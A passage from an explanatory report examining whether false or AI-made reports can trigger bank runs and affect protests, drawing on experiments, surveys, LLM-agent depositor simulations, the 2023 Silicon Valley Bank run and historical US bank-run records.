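Each bank in the experiment had two depositors. If both kept their money in, each got 60 points at a strong bank or 50 at a weak one. If only one withdrew, that person got 40 and the other got nothing, and if both withdrew, they got 20 each. The first group of participants knew how strong their bank was. The second group did not, but they could see how many depositors had withdrawn at one of the first group's banks. Some of them knew that their own bank was as strong as the one they observed, and others knew that the two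 banks' strengths were unrelated.

The three researchers' 2015 presentation of the work, *Understanding contagious bank runs*, gives these results for the second group:

| What depositors knew about the two banks | Withdrew after seeing a withdrawal at the other bank | Withdrew after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | 52% | 13% |
| Unrelated | 21% | 16% |

When depositors did not observe another bank, 23% withdrew. A run spread strongly to a bank of the same strength, but there was no clear sign that it spread to an unrelated one. The researchers also asked depositors to rate their beliefs from 0 to 1. At the equally strong banks, seeing a withdrawal raised the expectation that the other depositor would withdraw from 0.31 to 0.52, and lowered confidence in the bank from 0.60 to 0.50. Depositors' decisions followed their expectations about the other depositor much more closely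 than their confidence in the bank. They seem to have withdrawn mainly because they expected the other depositor to react to the news by withdrawing, which is how Morris and Shin's publicity multiplier works.

In *An experiment on the causes of bank run contagions*, Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2014) found that runs could also spread between unrelated banks. Their 240 students played 30 rounds in markets with two banks of ten depositors each. In every round, five depositors at each bank needed their money early and five could wait. Depositors at the first bank knew whether it could sell its investments quickly at a good price. Among those who could wait, 15% withdrew early when the bank could sell on those terms and 71% when it could not. Depositors at the second bank knew only how many people had withdrawn from the first and how easily their own bank could have sold its investments in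 the previous round.

When the two banks were always in the same condition, the share of patient depositors who withdrew from the second bank rose from 23% after five withdrawals at the first to 68% after ten. When the banks' conditions were independent, the share still rose, from 34% to 71%, but less steadily. The correlation was 0.59 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. With independent banks, an increase in withdrawals at the first could set off a run at the second, but a decrease did not calm depositors as much.

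The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, runs spread more readily between connected banks. Brown and his co-authors had only 72 decisions in their comparison for unrelated banks, and the five-point difference they found has a rough margin of error of 19 points either way, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Chakravarty and his co-authors also used larger banks and many more rounds, which gave people time to get into the habit of following the other bank. A false report about one bank is probably most dangerous to other banks that depositors think are like it, whether or not they are.

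### False popularity

Depositors copy each other partly because one person's withdrawal can cost another money. People choosing a song don't face that risk, but they may still take its popularity as a sign that it is good. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, 2008) tested self-fulfilling prophecies on a music website where 12,207 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

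Salganik and Watts first recorded real download counts for a set of songs. They then split later visitors between a version of the site with the true counts and versions that reversed the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then did as well or as badly as their false rank implied. The very best songs, however, recovered their popularity in the long run, so the false ranking only partly came true. People also downloaded fewer songs in total when the ranking was false.

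A song can recover because some listeners ignore the ranking. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how this might happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option a little more popular, which gives the next people more reason to choose it, until it takes the lead. A good song near the bottom of a list remains available while this slow correction happens, but a sound bank that has closed cannot win its customers back.

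In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor planted much smaller lies. Over five months on a news-sharing website, they gave randomly chosen comments a single false vote for or against. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. After a false vote in favour, the next person to see the comment was 32% more likely to vote for it too, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average.

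False votes against a comment had no lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some readers followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out. MIT News also reported that false praise attracted more praise in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. Watts, who was not involved, wondered whether people on that site were simply inclined to be positive.

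People may not correct false alarms the way readers corrected false negative votes on the website. A reader can judge a comment by reading it and correct its rating with one click that everybody else will see, but a depositor cannot judge a bank by looking at it, and other depositors do not see her decision to leave her money there. A depositor who wrongly trusts a bank could also lose her savings, whereas a reader who wrongly votes for a comment loses nothing. These differences may explain why false praise lasted longer on the website while bad news had the stronger effect in Chakravarty and his co-authors' laboratory.

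Better information also seems to help people resist false popularity. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos and colleagues (2016) moved films up and down the rating lists of a real video-on-demand service, where customers paid to watch. The false positions affected what people did at first, but later ratings soon returned the films to about where they belonged. The researchers tentatively attribute this to customers already knowing something about these films, unlike the songs by unknown bands. If so, a false report about a well-known local shop should fade sooner than one about an obscure bank's balance sheet.

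None of these experiments tested AI-made signals. Muchnik and his co-authors planted one vote on a comment, while somebody with AI agents could plant thousands, with written reasons for each. This might sway readers more or make them suspicious, and we can't tell which from the effect of a single vote.

### Expecting a large crowd at a protest

Real protesters sometimes become less willing to join as the crowd grows, unlike the rioters in Granovetter's model. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied university students in Hong Kong before a march in the city's antiauthoritarian movement. They asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would go, and rewarded accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told some of the students, chosen at random, how many of the others really planned to go. They then asked for new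 guesses, and after the march they asked who had gone.

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people were going than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer were. Their decisions to march were therefore strategic substitutes. *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, found further support for this in survey answers and in the behaviour of students who received no information.

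The most likely reason is free-riding. Marching takes up an afternoon and may lead to trouble with the police, but a supporter benefits from a successful march even without attending. If the march is going to be huge anyway, one more person hardly matters. A large crowd is also safer and probably more fun, which should have made the students more willing to go, but this effect was evidently weaker.

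Several later experiments in Germany have had mixed results. In *Free-Riding for Future*, Johannes Jarke-Neuert, Grischa Perino and Henrike Schwickert (2021) recruited 1,510 adults in the four largest German cities two weeks before a climate protest. They used randomly assigned information to change the share of the others each person expected to go. When that share rose by one percentage point, a person's own chance of going fell by 0.67 percentage points on average.

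Anselm Hager and co-authors found both patterns in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2022). They ran two experiments in Germany, one with supporters of a right-leaning movement and one with supporters of a left-leaning movement, before protests at which each side faced a counter-protest. They showed people either low or high official estimates of turnout on each side. A higher estimate for their own side made the right-leaning supporters less willing to protest and the left-leaning supporters more willing. The researchers think that people on the left had stronger social reasons for going. Estimates of the opposing side's turnout made no difference to either group. The experiments measured whether people intended to protest, which is a poor guide to whether they actually went.

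An earlier experiment by the same team, *Political Activists as Free Riders* (2021), concerned campaigning, not protest. The team worked with a large European party during a national election and told some of its canvassers how many fellow canvassers planned to take part. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had believed canvassed less.

Friends' plans can influence a person's decision to protest more than total turnout does, so someone might stay at home on hearing that 100,000 strangers are marching but go on hearing that five friends are. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen students in Hong Kong an indirect incentive to attend one protest, and varied how many students in the same subject and year received it. Students who attended were more likely to go to another protest a year later, although their political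 views had not changed. This effect depended on enough students in their own subject and year having received the incentive too.

A false report of a large crowd could therefore reduce turnout at a protest. Suppose that 10,000 people support a cause and 2,000 of them would normally march, but a fake video raises the turnout they all expect by ten percentage points. If they respond as the Germans in the climate experiment did, their chance of going falls by 6.7 points and only about 1,330 march. A false report that hardly anyone was coming might instead increase turnout. Among people like the left-leaning supporters in Hager's experiment, however, the fake video of a large crowd would probably increase turnout.

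A false report of a march may give a supporter a reason to stay at home, because she can leave the marching to others and still share the benefit. A depositor gains nothing from leaving the withdrawing to others, so a false report of a queue at the bank gives her a reason to join it, at least until the money has nearly run out.

A false report of a riot could draw people in or keep them away. All of these protests had a set date and place, and people already knew that somebody would turn up. With a riot, a false report might supply the time and place as well as the expected numbers, and someone who wants to loot a shop benefits from a crowd that keeps the police busy. A riot is therefore closer to Granovetter's model than a planned march is. Researchers can't ethically spread a false report of a riot as an experiment, so the evidence on this has to come from records of real unrest.

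## Surveys and simulations of panic caused by AI-made content

In February 2025, the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a survey of 500 people in Britain. They showed participants false, AI-made claims that bank customers' money was unsafe. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% said they were "extremely likely" to move their money after seeing the claims, and another 27.2% said they were "somewhat likely" to.

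The two firms also projected that every £10 spent on social media adverts could move up to £1 million of deposits, though no bank lost deposits in the study. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classified the study as a hazard in its monitor of harm from AI, because no run had taken place (*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, 2025).

### From adverts to withdrawals

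The estimate starts with 1,000 adverts, apparently meaning 1,000 people who each see one. The researchers expected at least 405 of them to withdraw the average UK balance of £8,267, a total of about £3.3 million. They thought the total could reach £10.7 million if people also shared the claims. At the same average balance, about 1,300 people would be withdrawing their money, most of whom would never have seen an advert.

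Tech Monitor does not explain the figure of 405. It is consistent with assuming that 80% of the people who said "extremely likely" and half of those who said "somewhat likely" would really withdraw. We can't learn those shares from a poll. If they were 10% and 2%, only 39 people would withdraw, and the total would be about £320,000.

People's answers to such questions can be a poor guide to what they do. *Keep calm and bank on* (Sandri, Grigoli and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 6,327 Americans seven weeks after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a large US bank that lost more than $40 billion of deposits in a day. It asked them how likely they were to withdraw money in the next year for fear that their own bank would fail. Before they read any news about banks, their average answer was 4.7 on a ten-point scale. On average, they gave their own bank an 18% chance of failing within a year. Yet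 more than 80% called their deposits safe or very safe, so an answer of "somewhat likely" may be weak evidence that a person will withdraw money.

Sandri and his co-authors used a control group to deal with this. They told roughly 1,000 randomly chosen people that Silicon Valley Bank had failed after a run, told roughly 2,000 others nothing, and compared how each group's answers changed. The news raised the stated likelihood of withdrawing by 0.17 points. The researchers estimated from answers to other questions that someone who learned of the failure would withdraw about 2% to 3% of the deposits at their main bank.

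If 1,000 British customers with average balances reacted as the Americans did, they would move between £165,000 and £250,000. The British estimate is 13 to 20 times as large. Some of that difference is reasonable, since the Americans read true news about somebody else's bank, and a claim that your own bank is failing should be more alarming.

The American estimate also roughly agrees with what happened in 2023. Only about a third of the people surveyed had heard of Silicon Valley Bank, so withdrawals of 2% to 3% among them would come to between 0.7% and 1% of all deposits. The actual outflow from US banks in the days after the failure was about 0.7%. The comparison is inexact, though, because people said they would move much of the money they withdrew to other banks, which wouldn't change total deposits.

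Neither Tech Monitor nor the Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail mentions a control group in the British study. Without one, we don't know how many of the 304 people who said they were likely to move their money would have said so anyway. To tell whether AI made any difference, the researchers would also have had to show some people claims written by a person.

People who see an advert also may not read or believe it. The poll showed people the claims directly, whereas people on social media can scroll past. Even in the American survey, Sandri and his co-authors dropped the 5% of people who spent the least time on each information screen, generally under a second, because they probably hadn't read it. Moving £1 million would take about 121 average balances. For £10 of advertising to move that much at the British study's rates, about 300 people would have to read the claims, or about 90 if sharing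 multiplied the withdrawals as the researchers assumed.

Deposit insurance is another difficulty. The average balance of £8,267 was less than a tenth of the £85,000 that Britain's scheme protected at the time. But many customers don't know their money is protected. Only one in four Americans in the 2023 survey knew the insurance limit. Telling people about deposit insurance made them less likely to say they would withdraw, enough to offset the average effect of the news about Silicon Valley Bank. A statement from the Federal Reserve that the banking system was sound had a similar effect, but one from President Biden reassured only his own voters.

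Multiplying by the average balance could overstate or understate the loss. About half of the American households had less than $10,000 in the bank, while nearly 9% had more than $100,000. The estimate would be too high if mostly people with small balances responded to a false report. But people with more than $100,000 were more anxious about banks, and a few of them could move more money than hundreds of ordinary customers.

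Even £3.3 million, or about $4.2 million, is tiny next to a large bank's reserves. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* reports that Silicon Valley Bank had $13.0 billion in liquid assets (cash and things it could quickly turn into cash), roughly 3,000 times as much. About 1.3 million customers with average British balances would have to withdraw their money to use up the $13.0 billion. At the study's rate of 405 in 1,000, about 3.1 million customers of the same bank would have to see the adverts for that many to withdraw.

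The share of a bank's customers who see a false report therefore matters more than the sum that 1,000 of them might move. Most banks would be in serious trouble if 40% of all deposits left in a day, but the poll gives no reason to think that a false report would reach all of a bank's customers, or that they would know others had seen it. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the online bank Revolut, told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but still possible, and the poll doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

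### Testing what a bank should reply

A later American survey tested what might calm people who have already seen an alarming post. The *Online Appendix for “Bank Run, Interrupted”* describes the survey, which 1,200 people took in March 2025. They all imagined having some uninsured deposits, hearing about a run on another local bank, and reading a popular user's post that urged people to withdraw. The researcher then divided them at random into eight groups. One group got no further information, and another read a headline about the weather as a placebo. A third imagined meeting a friend who had withdrawn money from their bank. Four groups read reassurances from their bank, the president or the Federal Reserve, and the last saw the title of an article about bank runs in the Great Depression.

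This survey compares replies to a panic. It can't measure how much panic the post caused, because every group saw the post. With about 150 people in each group, two groups would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

One person who would withdraw their money wrote that "rumors become reality when enough people panic", which is close to Diamond and Dybvig's theory. Another, who would not, pointed out that the post offered no evidence and that a real emergency would be headline news.

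The survey was a check on a larger simulation. *Bank Run, Interrupted* used a language model to answer as depositors of different ages, incomes and education levels. Direct, personal messages from the bank, with strong reassurance and an explicit statement about its survival, substantially reduced the simulated depositors' intention to withdraw. The simulation then placed 600 depositors in a network, each with eight neighbours on average, to project how withdrawals would spread.

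Simulation is a cheap way to compare draft messages before a crisis, but the human sample used to check it represents some of the simulated people poorly. A quarter of the simulated people had not finished high school, compared with 1% of the human sample, or about a dozen people. If people with less schooling respond differently to a bank's email, a dozen answers spread over eight groups would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

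### Banks full of simulated depositors

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), by Shreshth Rajan and Christopher Ruaño, simulates three banks modelled on Silicon Valley Bank; First Republic, which failed seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank; and a safer regional bank. Each has 50 depositors with equal balances, who differ in whether they are insured, how much risk they tolerate and how far they trust social media.

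The simulation runs for 50 rounds, each standing for about four hours. In every round, a language model receives a description of one depositor, the bank's true financial condition, the share of depositors who withdrew in the previous round and recent posts by that depositor's neighbours in the network. It outputs "withdraw" or "stay" and can write a post for the neighbours to read in the next round. The bank pays from its cash first, then sells other assets at a loss of 10% to 15%. Withdrawals raise a published measure of the bank's default risk, which gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. A bank fails if it can't pay or if total withdrawals pass a fixed limit, 25% of deposits for the simulated Silicon Valley Bank.

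Rajan and Ruaño based the network on tweets from March 2023, collected for an earlier study of the Silicon Valley Bank run. A few accounts had produced most of the retweets, so they gave a few simulated depositors far more connections than the rest. They measured how often tweets about Silicon Valley Bank were followed within hours by tweets about other banks. This spillover was about a fifth as strong for the safer bank as for First Republic, so they weakened the safer bank's links in the simulation to match.

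In the main run with language models, the simulated Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits, and First Republic failed after losing 40%. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. Rajan and Ruaño then varied the connections between the banks, with 20 runs for each combination:

| What could spread the panic | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None of the three channels | 0 of 20 |
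| News of Silicon Valley Bank's trouble | 1 of 20 |
| Ties among depositors at the same bank | 1 of 20 |
| Customers with accounts at both banks | 4 of 20 |
| Shared customers and ties among depositors | 13 of 20 |
| All three | 17 of 20 |

Shared customers and social ties had a much larger effect together than either had alone. A customer of both banks could bring the fear to First Republic, and social ties could then spread it. The effect of adding news is less certain, because a difference between 13 and 17 failures could easily be due to chance. Rajan and Ruaño also report a sharp tipping point once the news spillover reaches about 0.10 on their scale, which is hard to reconcile with the 13 failures that occurred without any news spillover.

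The banks failed in the same order as in 2023, but this is weak evidence for the model because Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline, gave it the lowest failure limit, and made the regional bank both safer and harder for panic to reach. The trouble at the first bank was also real within the simulation, and no depositor received a false report about a sound bank. The results therefore concern how panic spreads after it has begun, not whether a false report could start it.

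### Are language models like depositors?

The instructions in Rajan and Ruaño's simulation tell the language model that a depositor is more likely to withdraw when many neighbours are worried, so some of the contagion comes from the instructions. The simulated depositors also see the bank's true condition in every round, which real customers cannot do.

Rajan and Ruaño compared the language model's choices with those of people in one laboratory experiment. As the risky bank became more vulnerable, the model moved towards a safer bank and, at the highest level of vulnerability, withdrew early more often, as people did. But its choices varied less than theirs, and in a crowd like Granovetter's that variation can decide whether a riot grows. When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula for fear, the main patterns stayed the same. This makes the network results more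 credible, but it also means the language model contributed little to them.

Changing the language model can reverse the outcome of a simulation. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models as the depositors of a bank that would survive if enough of them kept their money in it. Each run had 15 depositors, all played by the same model, and lasted up to 12 rounds. The bank failed in 77% of the runs, although nobody had spread a false report or told the models to cause trouble. It survived all five runs with DeepSeek but failed in all five with each of four other models, including Claude Sonnet and two versions of GPT. Such different results suggest that the models are not all good substitutes for the same human depositors.

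The simulation may have made failure more likely by asking depositors for a probability of withdrawing, then using it to decide at random whether they withdrew. A depositor who gives a 10% probability in each of 12 rounds has a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point. A person with the same slight doubt might leave the money in the bank throughout.

Fu and colleagues also let depositors form coalitions whose members promised to keep their money in the bank, a promise the simulation enforced. The share of runs that ended in failure fell from 77% to 26%. Even depositors who had not joined were less inclined to withdraw. Across the experiments, the promises worked best when many people made them early. Nothing would hold real customers to such a promise, so a social media campaign in which people say they are staying would probably do less.

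If customers let AI agents manage their accounts, language models would make the actual decisions, so these simulations would not need to be compared with human behavior. False news can also affect automated trading. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that shared false news raised pricing errors in simulated markets to five to seven times the baseline.

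Surveys and simulations can estimate a plausible size for the first wave of withdrawals and show how sensitive it is to insurance, reassurance and links between customers, but they can't establish that a run would happen. The British researchers had to assume how many people would follow through and how far the claims would spread, while Rajan and Ruaño had to write rules for how depositors respond to each other.

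## Bank records: do rumours bring down sound banks?

Economists explain bank failures in two ways, which Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) call the bank runs view and the solvency view in *Failing Banks*. A false rumour is much more dangerous under the bank runs view, in which frightened depositors can destroy a bank that could have repaid them all. The bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model is perfectly sound, while the bank in Goldstein and Pauzner's can be weak but still solvent. Under the solvency view, banks fail because of bad loans, fraud or losses from rising interest rates, and runs mostly bring down banks that have already lost too much money to survive.

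Economists disagree about how much panic contributes to bank failures. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz gave bank runs a large role in their account of the Great Depression, as Ben Bernanke did in his account of the 2008 crisis. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason studied individual banks in the Depression and found that weak fundamentals explained the failures better than panic did.

A bank's accounts from before a run, and cases of sound banks that stayed open through one, are better evidence than a count of failed banks that had queues outside. We would expect queues under either view, so the count can't settle the question.

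### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose steeply in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning.

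Uninsured deposits made up 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's total, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases study of 2023 bank failures* (2026). Many of the bank's customers discussed the danger in public. American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?* describes venture capitalists and company founders announcing on Twitter that they were taking their money out. Cookson, Fox and colleagues studied these posts in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023, last revised August 2025). They reported in the June 2023 draft that investors' tweets using the bank's stock symbol came first, and a surge of general tweets about the bank followed later in the day. Between 8 and 13 March, people posted 6,528 tweets about a run on the bank, roughly five times as many as for First Republic, the next most discussed.

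Some of the posts contained clear misinformation, but the alarm was largely about real losses, one of which the bank had just announced. This was therefore not a case of a false report coming true.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank could still have been a panic. Bonds normally repay their full value if held to the end, so a bank can sometimes wait out a loss on them if its depositors stay. But it may have to pay those depositors higher interest in the meantime, and some losses are too big to wait out. Economists still disagree about whether Silicon Valley Bank could have waited out its losses if its customers had stayed calm.

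### Twitter and the other banks

Cookson and his co-authors also asked whether Twitter made things worse for other banks. They collected 5.4 million tweets about US banks, posted by about 545,000 users between January 2020 and 13 March 2023. They measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the run, because during the run people would naturally tweet more about banks whose shares were already falling.

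Banks with high earlier exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run, according to Cookson and colleagues. In their June 2023 draft, the gap was 6.6 points for the most exposed third of banks. In both versions, banks with more exposure also had larger withdrawals in the first quarter of 2023. In the draft, uninsured deposits fell most at exposed banks that relied heavily on them and had large unrecognised losses.

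Tweets seem to have mattered most at banks that were already vulnerable. In the draft's comparison of banks at high risk from both losses and uninsured deposits, share prices fell by about 30% between 6 and 14 March at the banks that attracted the most tweets, and by about 15% at those that attracted few.

In the 2023 version, negative tweets appeared to cause immediate falls in share prices, and the effect was about ten times as strong when the tweet came from someone in the start-up community. The 2025 version instead finds that the amount of attention a bank receives amplifies the risk of a run, particularly when people retweet the posts widely, but negative sentiment does not. This fits Morris and Shin's theory, in which public news is powerful because everyone knows that others have seen it.

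However, the study can't show that Twitter caused the losses. Exposure to Twitter was not random, and customers of the banks that people tweet about may also phone each other, share investors and sit in the same group chats. If so, some of the extra loss would have happened without Twitter. The draft's results were stronger when it measured exposure to the start-up community alone, which gives this explanation some support.

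Share prices are also an imperfect stand-in for withdrawals. An investor may sell a bank's shares because she expects its profits to fall, even if no depositor has withdrawn money. The deposit figures are quarterly, so they can't show whether customers withdrew before or after the tweets. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner avoided both problems by using confidential records of individual payments between banks, which show withdrawals within the day.

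### The depositors who left

In May 2026 the FDIC published a day-by-day study of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed between March and May 2023. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature lost half their deposits in three business days, according to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*, and First Republic lost nearly as much. Banking Dive reported that customers with fully insured deposits generally did not run. Even among uninsured customers, the largest depositors were the most likely to leave.

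| Bank | Balance that made a customer a "top depositor" | Top depositors' share of all deposits | Share of top depositors who ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $49 million | 39% | 74% |
| Signature | $16 million | 62% | 65% |
| First Republic | $6 million | 50% | 74% |

At Silicon Valley Bank, if the top depositors who ran had average balances for their group and took everything, they withdrew about 29% of all deposits (0.74 × 39%), more than half of what the bank lost. A customer with $49 million in one bank probably has a finance director, a lawyer and investors who call when something is wrong. Such customers may have read the tweets too, but they had many other ways to hear the news.

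Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, questioned the social media explanation in September 2026, when she announced the *initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank*. The review listed the bank's uninsured deposits, 94% of the total, among the weaknesses that existed before the run. Her challenge also drew on a separate analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Challenges Social Media Story Behind SVB Collapse* (2026). The review adds little new evidence so far. Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026) reports that the preliminary findings assess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews.

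Uninsured deposits and social media can both help explain a bank run. Customers with uninsured money have a reason to run, and a public conversation may lead many of them to do so on the same day. Cookson and his co-authors found that Twitter exposure and older risks, such as uninsured deposits, reinforced each other.

The review is also politically contentious. In February 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, questioned why Bowman had hired a consulting firm to examine a failure the Fed had already reviewed, according to MLex (2026). In a June letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), senators told Bowman that the firm, Starling Trust Sciences, appeared to have a significant conflict of interest. They cited a report on bank supervision that the firm had published in April, and complained that Bowman had refused to respond to their earlier requests.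 Randal Quarles, a former Fed vice chair, had done work for the firm, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

In July the senators wrote to the Fed's inspector general, citing a Politico report that the contractor wanted more time and new terms. The dispute is mainly about whether supervisors or looser rules were to blame for the failure. That is some reason to treat the review with caution, but it doesn't affect the FDIC's deposit records.

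### What failing banks looked like beforehand

Few banks failed in 2023, and deposit insurance and central bank loans may have prevented other failures. *Failing Banks* therefore starts in 1863, long before the United States had either. Its data cover about 37,000 banks, more than 5,000 of which failed.

Most of the failures were predictable. The banks' bad loans rose for several years, their capital shrank, and they came to depend on expensive borrowing. Given one bank that failed within a year and one that did not, a simple formula using published accounts would give the failing bank the higher risk score about 86% of the time before deposit insurance, and 90% to 95% of the time since. Runs were common before deposit insurance, when deposits fell by an average of 13% between a bank's last accounts and its failure, compared with 2% afterwards. But failures with runs were as predictable as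 failures without them.

This is evidence against the idea that panic strikes sound banks at random. It is weaker evidence against Goldstein and Pauzner's model, in which depositors also run on weak banks. Testing that model requires knowing whether the weak banks could have repaid everyone if nobody had run.

Correia and colleagues looked at how much receivers, the officials who wind up failed banks, recovered from the banks' assets. On average, they recovered 52% of the assets' book value. Suppose a bank owes $90 for every $100 of assets on its books, and the receiver recovers $52. Even if closing the bank destroyed a fifth of the assets' value, they were worth only $65 before it closed, so the bank was already $25 short of what it owed.

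Runs on weak but solvent banks could explain fewer than 8% of bank failures before deposit insurance if closing a bank destroyed none of its value, and 22% if it destroyed 20%. The three economists call both assumptions extreme. One could argue for a higher loss, since a receiver who sells during a panic may find few buyers. Still, government examiners at the time reached a similar conclusion, blaming runs or a lack of cash for fewer than 2% of the failures they classified.

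### Runs that banks survived

A study of failures leaves out every sound bank that survived a run. To include these banks, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search an archive of 372 million old newspaper articles. They found 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934. For national banks, which had federal charters and published accounts, the method found about 95% of the runs and other events in four hand-compiled lists.

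They scored the strength of each national bank from its accounts for the previous year, so that the score could not reflect the run. Then they compared what happened:

| National banks | Chance of a run in a year | Increase in the chance of failure after a run |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest tenth | about 1.1% | 59 points |
| All | 0.39% | 38 points |
| Strongest tenth | under 0.25% | about 10 points |

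Strong banks suffered fewer runs and survived most of them. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of a bank's yearly chance of failing in a run, which is one in 150 for the weakest banks and at most one in 4,000 for the strongest.

Even the 10-point figure may be too high, because some banks that looked strong in their published accounts were not. Such accounts can miss fraud or recent losses. Newspapers also tended to overlook runs at small banks, especially runs that did no lasting damage. Among large banks, where reports are more complete, a run raised the chance of failure by 33 percentage points for most banks but only about 6 points for the strongest third.

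*What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026), a summary of the paper on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, made the stronger claim that the strongest banks "essentially never fail" after a run. A version of the paper dated a week later gives the 10-point figure, which is low but not negligible.

Most banks survived the runs reported in the newspapers, whereas a run always destroys the bank in the standard versions of Diamond and Dybvig's and Goldstein and Pauzner's models. Many banks paid everyone who asked, and some made a show of having a truckload of cash delivered. Sometimes owners put in their own money, or other banks lent some. About 28% of the surviving banks closed for a time, often reopening after an examiner had checked that they were solvent. In about a tenth of all runs, newspapers mentioned help or an inspection from the local clearing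 house, an association of banks that settled payments among its members.

A run at one bank raised the chance of a run at another in the same city the following year by about 3.5 percentage points, from an average of less than 0.4%. Runs that coincided with a run at another local bank were 14 percentage points less likely to end in failure, which suggests that depositors were withdrawing from sound banks as well as unsound ones. But about 30% of these runs still ended in failure, so the depositors' fear was often reasonable.

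### Runs that started with false information

Correia and colleagues also identified runs that newspapers blamed on a specific piece of misinformation or confusion. They counted a run only if the article made clear that the information was false, and if the trigger was not bad news about the bank, other banks or the local economy. These criteria are very close to the first two conditions of the four-part test.

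Researchers found 53 runs on national banks that were set off by false rumours, some of them cases of mistaken identity. Their figures imply about 1,100 runs in all. The bank failed after about 11% of the false-rumour runs, or roughly six, compared with about 40% of other runs. None of the failed banks was in the strongest third. At least one was deeply insolvent, so the false rumour only exposed the problem. Its depositors got back 29% of their money.

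This is the best statistical evidence on whether false reports bring down sound banks, but the sample is small. The published failure rates imply that only about a dozen of the 53 runs were at strong banks. Even if the true chance of failure were 22%, there would be a 5% chance of no failures in twelve runs.

Newspaper reports may also understate the danger of false rumours. A journalist could safely call a rumour false if the bank was still open a month later. If the bank had failed, the same rumour would have looked like a warning, as Merton pointed out with his invented bank. Some sound banks that false rumours destroyed could therefore be missing from the 53 and counted as ordinary failures. The low recovery rates suggest there were not many of them.

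A false rumour could do harm even when the bank survived. Deposits and loans fell by about 5% of the bank's earlier assets. The deposits came back within two years, but the bank was still lending less after three. The rumour had no clear effect on total deposits or lending in the city, because customers moved their money to other local banks.

In *Bank Failures*, a review of the wider research, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) also conclude that runs rarely caused strong banks to fail. The same economists wrote all three works and relied on much of the same American history, so the works should not count as three independent confirmations.

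### Insurance and personal ties

In March 2001 a large cooperative bank in Gujarat, India, collapsed, and customers of a solvent cooperative bank nearby began withdrawing their money too. Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri studied minute-by-minute records of these withdrawals in *Understanding Bank Runs* (2012). Uninsured depositors were more likely to run, but some insured depositors ran too. People were more likely to withdraw if others in their social network had done so. Long-standing customers and those who had borrowed from the bank were less likely to withdraw.

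Friends could therefore spread the fear, but people who knew the bank well were harder to frighten. Correia and colleagues cite the study as evidence that strong ties with depositors help banks withstand runs. Many customers who left did not return, so the run hurt the bank even though it had been solvent all along.

Martin, Puri and Ufier followed individual accounts at a distressed US bank and found that uninsured customers left after bad news from regulators. Both ordinary deposit insurance and a temporary extension of it reduced the outflow. The bank also raised its interest rates on fixed-term deposits and attracted new insured deposits, which largely replaced the money it had lost. A sound bank that loses customers to a false rumour might do the same if it has enough time.

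The old survival rates are a limited guide to the present, mainly because banks now have less time to respond to a run. A bank in 1893 could lock its doors, wait for an examiner and reopen, whereas Silicon Valley Bank lasted less than two days after its announcement. But insurance now covers most ordinary savers, and a solvent bank can borrow from the central bank against good assets.

A wholly false report about a sound bank is therefore much more likely to drive away some of its customers than to close it. The danger is greatest at banks that get most of their money from a small number of large, uninsured customers who know each other. If such a bank also has real losses, a false report that exaggerates them may be hard to tell from a fair warning. The bank would probably protect itself better by phoning those customers with proof that it could pay them than by arguing on social media.

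## Riot and protest data: does news of unrest spread unrest?

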